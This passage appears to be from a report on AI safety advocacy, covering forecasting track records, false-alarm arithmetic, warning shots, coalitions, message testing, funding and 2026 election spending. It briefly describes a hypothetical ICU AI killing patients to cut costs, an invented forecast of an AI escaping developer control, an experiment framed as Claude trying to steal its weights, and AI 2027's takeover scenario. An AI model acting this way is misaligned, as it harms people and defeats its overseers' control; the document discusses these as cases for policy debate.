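The statement includes a request for a new trial because the old one may already be misleading. RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio analyzed the participants' conversations and found that the chatbots frequently gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models could remove it even if users' lab skills stayed the same. A new trial should include people with some university biology, who may benefit more than beginners because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. The results would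 also need to come out quickly, or the official would again have evidence only about last year's models.

### Does careful language give officials permission to do nothing?

Some advocates will object that the overconfident sentence would get more done. Busy ministers do sometimes hear "we are much less sure" and move on to the next problem, and company lobbyists sometimes quote the doubt and leave out the warning. Careful wording probably fails to persuade some officials whom a frightening claim would have persuaded.

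Uncertainty is a reason to relax only if the truth can't be worse than the estimate. The laboratory trial did not rule out AI making beginners 2.6 times as likely to succeed, and an advocate should say so whenever someone cites the trial as proof of safety. Governments also prepare for many events they can't predict, such as a crisis over Taiwan, an example from Sarma and colleagues. The companies acted under uncertainty too, and an advocate can tell a minister who wants to wait for proof that Anthropic blocked biology questions without waiting for it.

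Officials are more likely to treat doubt as an excuse when the advocate delays the request or asks for far more than the evidence supports. A 10 percent chance of disaster may easily justify a trial and some emergency planning without justifying closing an industry. If the minister says, "But you admit you don't know," the advocate can answer, "That's why we're asking you to find out, and to decide now what you'll do if the answer is bad." Exaggeration can also damage trust. Leicht found that advocates who had relied on the biological threat lost credibility when early tests showed limited danger.

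## Giving warnings that may not come true

When an advocate warns of something that has a 5 percent chance of happening, it usually doesn't happen. After a few such warnings, listeners start to distrust the advocate, even if each warning was carefully worded. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, told a panel in December 2024 that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem" because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world."

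Sarah Guo, an investor on the same panel, made the broader charge that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. Some Victorian doctors feared that the motion of trains drove passengers insane, and New Yorkers in the 1880s had good reason to fear overhead electric wires, but no expert seems to have predicted human extinction from either. The Large Hadron Collider is a closer comparison. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it from opening in case it created a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists agreed that the collider was safe, but AI researchers disagree about whether AI is.

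### Four reasons why nothing happened

Sometimes the warning was false, for example if someone predicted that AI would cause a disaster by the end of 2025 and it didn't.

A warning can also be justified when the event is unlikely. A doctor who orders a biopsy of a lump that has a 5 percent chance of being cancer has not made a mistake if the result comes back clear.

In other cases people listened and prevented the harm. Programmers spent more than a decade fixing software that stored years as two digits. When few systems failed on January 1, 2000, much of the public concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

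Finally, the harm may not be due yet. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton predicted smarter-than-human AI within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say until 2043 that he was wrong.

Advocates can misuse the last three explanations. Anyone can claim to have prevented a disaster that didn't happen, so the claim needs evidence that somebody found and fixed specific faults. Programmers found many Y2K faults in the 1990s, but countries that spent much less on the problem, such as Italy, also had little trouble. Advocates can also make 20-year forecasts to avoid being proved wrong for most of their careers.

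In December 2024 an AI safety writer asked on social media for specific predictions of AI catastrophe whose dates had passed. Nobody sent one that qualified. People mainly sent calls for regulation, along with an old story about OpenAI. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of them probably shared the writer's views, so the lack of qualifying replies is weak evidence.

### What people actually said

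#### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. The company listed misleading news, impersonation and spam as possible misuses and released only a smaller version. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today." Journalists still write that OpenAI declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release," as in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, but that phrase does not appear in the announcement.

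OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. When it published the full model nine months after the announcement, it reported no strong evidence of misuse but admitted that it could not know about every threat. Its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

Many language researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. Seven years later, The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* used the episode as evidence that AI companies use fear to sell their products. But the episode is a poor example of a failed warning, because OpenAI had given a hedged warning about fake text, and AI-written spam did become common once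 models improved. The warning also came from a company, not from people campaigning for regulation.

#### The pause letter

The 2023 pause letter gave no date for a disaster, and no catastrophe followed when companies ignored it. Critics, including one in a *Forbes* opinion article, have treated requests like this as failed predictions. A fairer criticism would be that the request came too early, which is roughly what Dario Amodei now thinks.

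#### Biological weapons

In July 2023 Amodei warned a Senate subcommittee of a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" for a biological attack. The first tests were reassuring, with RAND reporting in January 2024 that attack plans teams wrote with chatbots did not differ significantly from plans written without them. Leicht says that by then the advocacy had led some officials to see the threat as much more urgent than the evidence justified.

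The three years covered by Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026 without a known large-scale attack of this kind. That does not refute the forecast, because he predicted an ability rather than an attack. Anthropic now believes that its models could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but the largest laboratory trial found no measurable benefit for beginners using models from 2025. The forecast was partly right at best, and nobody can score it properly because he put no number on "substantial risk."

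#### Low computing thresholds

Critics have a stronger case here. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed requiring developers of models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations to get outside audits, and to stop developing or withdraw any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy." The lower figure is a thousandth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. That summer, Meta had already released the weights of Llama 2, which was trained with more than 10^23 operations.

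Opponents circulate lists of such thresholds as proof that advocates expected disaster from models that turned out to be harmless. Defenders correctly reply that a threshold is not a prediction, and that most of the proposals would have imposed duties on developers without banning anything. But an official will reasonably take a threshold as a sign of where the advocate thinks the danger begins, and this one was much too low.

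#### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. In one ending, AI destroys humanity by mid-2030. They presented the scenario as one possible future. Vice President JD Vance mentioned it in an interview the next month.

Around the end of 2025, the group said AI would more likely automate coding in the early 2030s. Newspapers reported this as a delay to doomsday. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, a Romanian article based on one in The Guardian, also repeated the scientist Gary Marcus's dismissal of the scenario as fiction.

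In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75 percent. They also admitted an error in a graph they had published. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

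The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this had been less than 4 percent. They now expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows development, in 2027 a company could replace all its human researchers with AI and do better.

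In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of this a little below 50 percent and tells people to plan for both outcomes. A politician who cited *AI 2027* when it came out would have looked gullible in January 2026 and farsighted that November, and could look gullible again in 2028.

### An early warning about backlash

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, worried in 2023 that advocates had succeeded too soon. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. He feared that by 2028 people would have seen some ordinary harms and many benefits, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Advocates would then find it harder to get leaders' support just as the danger was becoming serious.

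Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that advocates say openly that dangerous AI might be decades away, work with researchers who study present harms, and think about how to protect politicians who had spoken up. A reader replied that AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would feel fooled. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed this was plausible or even likely.

The backlash came much sooner than he expected and was obvious by the Paris summit in February 2025. It then weakened because AI kept improving, which was roughly the reason the reader gave.

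### How much trust should false alarms cost?

Suppose an advocate warns of ten independent dangers and correctly estimates that each has a 5 percent chance of happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, even though the advocate's estimates were all accurate.

The listener should still lose some trust. Suppose that they began at even odds between two possibilities: that the advocate is calibrated, or that the warnings are empty and the dangers can't happen. Nothing would happen 60 percent of the time in the first case and always in the second. The listener should now give the first possibility a probability of

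0.60 / (0.60 + 1) = 0.37.

The result depends heavily on the chance that the advocate originally gave.

| Stated chance of each danger | Chance that none of the ten happens, if the advocate is calibrated | Probability that the advocate is calibrated, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 47% |
| 5% | 60% | 37% |
| 20% | 11% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When several warnings don't come true, an advocate who gave each danger a 50 percent chance loses nearly all credibility, while one who said 1 percent loses very little. If the advocate gave no number, listeners will guess one from memory, and those who remember a frightening meeting may well choose 50 percent.

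One accurate warning can repair much of the damage. Suppose the dangers in "empty" warnings do happen, but only 1 percent of the time. If exactly one of the ten warnings comes true, the listener's confidence should rise from 50 to about 78 percent.

Warnings about AI are rarely independent, though. Ten warnings about ten successive models may all depend on the same theory of how a model could escape. In the extreme case, where either all ten warnings come true or none do, ten failed warnings are no more evidence than one, and confidence should fall only to 49 percent.

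Katja Grace, who led a large survey of AI researchers, argues that a good lookout guarding a flock should give many false alarms. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to prevent one attack. She objects to the custom of giving people only one chance to be wrong, and wants detailed, scored records of their predictions.

A reader pointed out that the shepherd gives the warning but the neighbors have to respond to it. Losing the flock might be 100 times as bad as a false alarm for the shepherd but only 10 times as bad for a neighbor. If a false alarm counts as 1, a 5 percent chance of a wolf gives the shepherd an expected loss of 0.05 × 100, or 5, so it is worth giving the warning. A neighbor's expected loss is only 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, so it makes sense to stay at home. After enough of these warnings, nobody comes even when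 there is a wolf.

Voting for an unpopular bill often hurts legislators politically now, while the benefit is uncertain and goes mostly to other people. An advocate can help by stating how likely the warning is to come true and, when the probability is low, asking for something that demands little of legislators.

Research on weather warnings supports some of this. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants used advice that was sometimes wrong to decide whether to salt roads. Making false alarms slightly rarer did not significantly change what they did, but adding a probability to the advice led them to follow it more often and make better decisions. Participants learned within moments whether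 the advice had been right, whereas an official may wait years to find out whether a warning about AI was correct.

### Does advocacy itself cost scientists credibility?

John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements from a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain research finding to support for a particular policy. Participants found him about equally credible in every case, including when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, except when he called for more nuclear plants, which lowered his credibility. Kotcher and colleagues concluded that climate scientists have considerable freedom to advocate, but the result suggests that the choice of policy matters.

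Supporting a candidate seems riskier. Floyd Zhang (2023) told some participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. This made Trump supporters trust the journal less and made them less interested in its articles about COVID-19, while Biden supporters hardly changed their opinion. Both experiments tested the public's reaction to a single message, so a legislator who knows an AI researcher personally may react differently.

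### Most people expected too little

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had underestimated AI progress, whereas the charge of crying wolf implies that advocates overestimated it. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take 6 to 18 months to come true would have done well.

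Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters, but still predicted that AI would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI had scored 94 percent by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054, but OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026.

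Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was almost exactly right. But the median forecast for a hacking test was 20 percentage points too low, and hacking was the ability that surprised governments the next year.

Famous people's predictions look worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by mid-August, four of them as misses, including Hinton's claim that radiologists would become obsolete and Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so these five tell us little about forecasters in general. However, three of the four misses were about how quickly AI would change jobs, which is much harder to predict than a test score.

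Someone who is right about what AI can do may still be wrong about the harm. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated the technology, but they correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Besides the ability, harm requires somebody to misuse the AI, or the AI to misbehave, and then defenses to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ability has a 90 percent chance of arriving, that somebody then has a 30 percent chance of using it for an attack, and that defenses would fail 20 percent of the time. The chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 5.4 percent. When the ability does arrive, the chance rises only to 6 percent. Having predicted the ability is a reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of the first probability, but not yet their estimates of the other two.

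Critics can confuse the two as well. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026), who writes for a campaign against AI's everyday harms, wrote in late October that warnings of extinction distract from those harms and that there was no evidence of AI improving itself. Less than two weeks later, METR's estimate suggested that AI was already speeding up AI research considerably. Jones also complained that a researcher who had warned of extinction barely explained how it would happen. Advocates should answer that complaint, which METR's estimate does not address.

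### What Mythos and the Hugging Face hack changed

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers. The company withheld the model from the public but let selected organizations use it to find and fix weaknesses. Many people had heard similar claims before. Ingram recalls in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering."

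Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the company had switched off some normal protections for the test and that openly available models could already do some of the same work. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, security experts agreed that the model's abilities mattered but disputed the most alarming claims. Even so, Marcus concluded in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that governments needed to oversee releases, because outsiders could not tell a real warning from marketing.

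The White House changed course quickly. According to Bullock, it had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI and trying to override state safety laws. After the announcement, officials talked about balancing innovation with safety and even considered requiring approval before release, as with new medicines. Trump settled for the voluntary testing order in June.

Anthropic later made the model widely available with safeguards. Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* took this as a sign that the company had "played the media like a fiddle." But a temporary restriction is supposed to end. If defenders repaired serious flaws while it was in place, it served its purpose, even though it would still look like a false alarm to outsiders.

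The Hugging Face hack in July had more effect on views about control. Afterward, Governor Newsom and OpenAI both wanted stronger rules in California. People with other objections, including Ro Khanna and Trump, mostly did not change their minds.

Officials reacted mainly to the danger they had just seen. The tests in Trump's order measure hacking ability, so they would not catch a model that was unusually good at biology. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* adds that restricting access leaves more power with a few companies, and that governments spend too little on making computer systems harder to attack.

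### Waiting for a warning shot

Some advocates expect a "warning shot," a smaller AI disaster that convinces governments to prevent a larger one. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause frontier AI, thinks it is callous to hope for such a disaster and unwise to rely on one.

Elmore imagines an AI that controls equipment in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it decides this would minimize cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a bad software update. Relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story, and some argue about whether doctors should have kept the patients alive in the first place. Elmore concludes that people recognize a warning only if they already understand what it would mean. She says ChatGPT led her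 to change careers because she had spent years thinking about the implications of a machine that could hold a conversation.

The writer Gwern Branwen argues that a warning shot, by definition, does little damage, so anyone who wants to can call it a minor bug that the company has already fixed.

The events of 2026 partly contradict Elmore. Mythos and the Hugging Face hack moved some officials further in a few months than years of briefings had, and neither killed anyone. But the year's events also support her advice to prepare. Newsom could quickly order work on evaluators and a shutdown power because legislators had debated both in 2024. The White House had no suitable law when it became worried about Fable 5, so it used export controls.

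### Keeping a public record

An advocate who expects to give many warnings should write them down in a form that other people can check. Here is an invented example:

> We think there is a 15 percent chance that, by the end of 2027, an AI system will escape its developer's control and cause at least $100 million in damage. This assumes that no new law requires outside checks on containment. If such a law passes, we will replace the forecast. If nobody reports even a minor escape by the deadline, we will lower our estimate for 2028.

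This forecast has a date, a condition and a result that would count against the advocate. If the event doesn't happen, that shows very little, because the advocate gave it only a 15 percent chance. But out of 30 independent forecasts at 15 percent, four or five should come true, and if none did, the advocate's estimates were probably too high.

The test can also cover a whole movement. The writer who asked for failed predictions has committed to a clearer test than most campaigners have, saying that people may fairly accuse the AI safety community of crying wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years.

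Advocates should correct a claim in the same place they made it, and explain what was wrong and whether it changes the conclusion. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this with their graph. Advocates should correct allies too. A popular social media account once presented a laboratory experiment as Claude trying to steal its own weights, and one of the researchers replied publicly to clear up possible misunderstandings. Some readers thought the account had been fair, but the correction was still worthwhile because officials who later read the paper would see that the researchers had set up the situation.

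Advocates should also prepare for an incident with draft legal text, a cost estimate and the name of an engineer who can explain technical details to a legislator. They need a list of facts to establish before they connect the incident to their proposal, such as whether the AI acted without instructions and whether the proposed law would have applied. In Elmore's hospital story, the first reports blame a power cut. In a real emergency, the first reports might wrongly blame AI, so advocates should check them before calling a legislator.

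## Choosing allies, public messages and sources of money

ControlAI needed about three staff to recruit 125 British politicians, but passing or stopping a law usually takes more people and money than a safety group has. Advocates can seek help from organizations with other aims, from the public, and from wealthy donors or companies, but they lose some independence by accepting it. Allies expect loyalty, public supporters may want something different from what the organizers want, and opponents will ask what a donor gets in return.

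### The coalition against preemption

The groups that fought federal preemption together have little else in common. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, lists "family-first" conservatives, mothers who lost children to addictive AI companions, Nashville singers and Hollywood actors worried about voice cloning, and AI safety researchers. Labor unions also opposed preemption.

Encode started as a network of unpaid students, and Revanur found it hard to turn their enthusiasm into results. The group then began bringing together people who already had a stake in AI policy. She says the coalition held together because its members had learned to trust one another. An ally who has seen Encode read earlier bills accurately is more likely to accept its judgment on a clause, or at least to discuss a compromise. She doubts that all these groups would have found each other without a coordinator. She points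 out that the other side never managed to coordinate, as trade associations, companies and the White House kept disagreeing about how much to offer in return for preemption.

Revanur is describing her own work, and the coalition was trying to block a bill, which is easier than passing one. Its members could oppose the bill for different reasons, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that federal policy usually stays the same anyway. To pass a bill, the same groups would have to agree on its contents.

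Allies with other aims can also take over the agenda. After the SB 1047 veto, Dean Ball feared that unions would do this. Leicht worries that safety's champions will end up acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat." He thinks the preemption fight has already limited what safety groups can do, because they now depend on partners who refuse any deal.

Revanur says Encode has "very clear internal bright lines" that stop it from diluting its aims to please its partners. That probably helps, but outsiders can't check limits that a group keeps internal, and allies may be surprised when they run into one.

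The state laws show little sign of capture so far. The computing cluster in SB 1047 didn't weaken the bill's safety rules, and Illinois passed its audit requirements without adding child-protection rules. The federal bargain fits Leicht's warning better, because a coalition that hadn't yet seen Representative Trahan's text told her to reject any preemption deal.

### Should advocates build a mass movement?

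Some advocates want to go further and organize the public. Companies fought SB 1047 hard even though it was fairly moderate, and these advocates conclude that moderation achieves little without public pressure. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, argues that money wins political fights the public isn't following, but votes win once it is. Lobbyists do best while a subject is technical and few voters are following it.

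The post's main example is Britain's Online Safety Act. Campaigners for the law gained support after a teenager, Molly Russell, died and a coroner partly blamed content she had seen online. More than half a million people later signed a petition to repeal the act, but Parliament refused, and ministers have since extended it. The post attributes this to public concern for children, which crosses party lines.

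In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht argues that useful safety policies change as the technology changes, while large movements need simple demands that stay the same. If advocates had built a movement around stopping AI development at the level of GPT-4, its central demand would now be useless. Supporters also can't see the risk of extinction going down. Road safety campaigners could count deaths, so they could move from seat belts to speed limits and show their members why. Leicht expects that members of an AI safety movement, without a measure like that, would drift toward neighboring causes such as jobs, the environment or dislike of large companies.

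Leicht also thinks organizers could spoil the public support that already exists. Ninety-nine senators voted against the moratorium on state AI laws partly because they believed the opposition was genuine. If safety funders had spent the previous year organizing that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as artificial. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration were already tracking safety donors and discounting advice from the groups those donors fund.

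On February 28, 2026, PauseAI organized a march in London with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's existing harms. About 300 people came, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes the march as a success for cooperation between two camps that had long opposed each other, and says the two groups turned out in equal numbers.

But the marchers wanted many different things. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* found that they often talked about data centers and water. Some illustrators had come to protest against AI companies using their work. A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI develops, and an assembly might well choose something other than a pause. PauseAI's chief executive told the crowd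 that they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down. A demand that general is enough for a march, but a minister would need to know what to slow down and by how much.

Supporters can reply that the climate movement had the same problem and grew anyway. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits it with tying immediate harms, such as traffic pollution, to the long-term danger. Data centers are an obvious way for AI safety to do the same. By mid-2026 more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organizing against them, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Members of these groups mostly worry about water, noise and electricity bills. Safety advocates who join them will be part of a real movement, which answers the charge that advocates invented one, but they will have little control over what the movement asks for.

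Leicht prefers narrow organizations that each speak for a real constituency. His model is Encode, which combined its identity as a youth group with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. This approach seems better for most groups that also negotiate over bills, because negotiators have to be able to change position. A separate organization can lead the marches, as long as officials can tell the two apart. Research on radical flanks also suggests that this distinction is important.

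### Which harms move people to act?

Anyone who appeals to the public has to decide which danger to mention first. Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, tested this in a randomized trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. The lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterward.

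Environmental harm scored highest on the lab's index of willingness to act, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to human relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

The conditions probably resembled those in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, which appears to be the trial's funding proposal. The plan was for eight groups, with topics that included job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. If the final trial also had eight equal groups, each contained about 430 people, enough to detect large differences between messages but not small ones.

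The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that people in the lab's trial were most concerned about autonomous weapons but acted most on environmental harm. Anger was the only emotion that predicted whether someone would act. People were also more likely to act if they thought the harm was happening now, or if they worried about others they felt responsible for. The researchers did not assign these feelings at random, so the trial can't show that making people angrier would make them do more.

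The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scored every message relative to the best one, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act. The petition figure is a total for all the messages, so it doesn't show which ones worked. The participants had just read about AI at a researcher's request, which few voters ever do. News also affected the answers, and anger about child safety rose during the week when people were using the chatbot Grok to make sexual images. The trial came before the Hugging Face hack, so losing control of AI may seem less hypothetical to the public now.

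The lab would also like an AI safety movement to exist. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), one of its staff offered its research as guidance for a future one. The lab therefore has a motive to find messages that work, but no obvious motive to make messages about extinction look ineffective.

Messages about extinction also did badly in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk did badly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential change and can't see themselves in a story where everyone dies. Messages about jobs were only middling in the British trial, however, so advocates should test their own message on their own audience before spending much on it.

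The evidence is good enough to advise against opening a petition or an advertisement with extinction, but it applies much less to private meetings. ControlAI opened its briefings with extinction and still won many supporters. A politician in a meeting has time to ask questions and can act on the answers, whereas a person reading a leaflet may just feel powerless.

Advocates may be able to win support for AI policies without convincing people that AI could cause a catastrophe. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The messages it tested cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. Advocates speaking to conservatives should therefore probably begin by citing someone other than the head of an AI company.

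The computer scientist Andrew Ng criticizes this kind of message testing in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organizations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. Ng supports federal preemption and wants faster AI development, but his complaint is fair if a campaign talks about data centers only because the topic tested well.

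### Who pays the experts?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation, which got most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, funded the fellows through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention toward distant dangers and away from harms already happening. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and did not select fellows for their views on long-term risk.

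Two months later Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific association. Congress has few technical experts of its own, so both industry and its critics can gain access by supplying them. The source of a fellow's salary doesn't show what advice the fellow gave, but a senator who learns about the arrangement from a reporter may question even the fellow's good advice.

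The same questions now come up about the wider movement. The Miami Herald reports that people who join the backlash against AI find established groups already there, some funded by Moskovitz and by Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on how to warn viewers about rogue AI. Viewers will care whether anyone paid for these videos.

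#### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin while he and his wife were having dinner. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, which had three full-time employees at the time. There were two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*).

OpenAI said it was gathering evidence for its lawsuit with Elon Musk, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the subpoenas routine. OpenAI requested documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode, and about Encode's contacts with him and with Mark Zuckerberg. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin answered that no such documents existed. But subpoena recipients told The Decoder that OpenAI had also demanded private communications about SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring.

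OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask about Musk. Encode had criticized its restructuring, and a company may want to know whether its opponent in court is secretly paying its critics. It is much harder to see why a lawsuit with Musk required messages about a safety bill. Any subpoena will frighten a group with three employees, and Encode worried that OpenAI might read its staff's texts and that private conversations with legislators might leak.

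Calvin said nothing publicly until Newsom had signed SB 53, because he did not want to distract from the bill. He then accused OpenAI of intimidation in a widely shared thread (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). The thread brought Encode more attention than it had ever had. Revanur condemned the tactics but restrained the rest of her criticism. She expected to face OpenAI's lobbyists in every state for years and thought a reputation for good faith would be more useful than a feud.

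That restraint was probably wise. OpenAI later called for SB 53 to be stronger, and Encode could support the change without taking back much of what it had said. Revanur thinks unhappy employees and public anger pushed the company to change, so the restraint may have had little effect. A simple funding history also helped, because it let Calvin give a short answer about Musk.

### Anthropic's money and Public First

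Super PACs raised the question of donors' motives on a much larger scale. Leading the Future, a network that wants light federal regulation, gets money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stricter rules. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic, and Dario Amodei has given money too.

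Without Anthropic's $20 million, candidates who favor regulation would have had much less help against Leading the Future, and safety groups could not easily have found the money elsewhere. Employees of an AI company may also understand the danger better than most donors. But Anthropic sells the product that these candidates would regulate. Opponents already accuse it of wanting rules that hurt its competitors, and they can cite every advertisement it helps pay for as another example.

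Transformer has also reported that Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections. But donations for research or lobbying can free up other donors' money for campaigns, which weakens the restriction.

Anthropic does not seem to control what the groups it funds say. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which fought Trahan's preemption deal even though Anthropic's draft bill would override some state rules. That is reasonable evidence of independence on one issue, though nobody can know what Carson's groups might have said about Anthropic without its money.

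### What the 2026 election figures show

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed (59 percent) won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates (85 percent) won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published the figures.

The comparison means very little, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 36 of its 48 candidates each had a 97 percent chance of winning and the other 12 had even odds. On average, about 41 would win even if the money had no effect. If all 17 of Public First's candidates had even odds, 10 or more would win by luck about 31 percent of the time. Measuring the money's effect would require estimating each candidate's chances before the spending began.

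Winning candidates also don't always do what their backers hoped. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favor of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Public First, an opposing group, helped to elect Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Both will enter Congress knowing how to write an AI bill, which may be more valuable than several votes from members who barely follow the subject.

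A donation to a candidate who is expected to win easily can still be useful. It may get the donor a meeting, and a group that wants to block laws needs fewer allies in office than one that wants to pass them.

Public opinion may have limited the effect of both networks. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Revanur argues that large spending works best when few voters care about the issue, as with cryptocurrency in 2024, or when it reinforces what voters already believe. If so, the safety side had the easier message to sell, and its spending explains less of its success.

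### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest between the two networks was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, ran for Congress on a platform that included mandatory safety testing and a possible kill switch. He was the only candidate Leading the Future opposed. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC had spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, who lost, and politicians took it as a warning. Leading the Future apparently hoped that opposing Bores would send politicians a similar warning about AI.

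It attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company, and safety donors responded by spending more than twice as much to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 39 percent to 35, with most of the votes counted.

Reports of the spending seem to contradict each other because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than $27 million | All the AI super PACs in the race, on both sides |
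| More than $19 million | All the safety super PACs supporting Bores |
| $15 million | Public First's network, in figures published after the November election |
| More than $13 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of that network, in figures published just after the primary |
| $3.3 million | You Can Push Back, funded by a cryptocurrency executive |
| $2.5 million | DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism |
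| More than $8 million | Leading the Future, opposing Bores |

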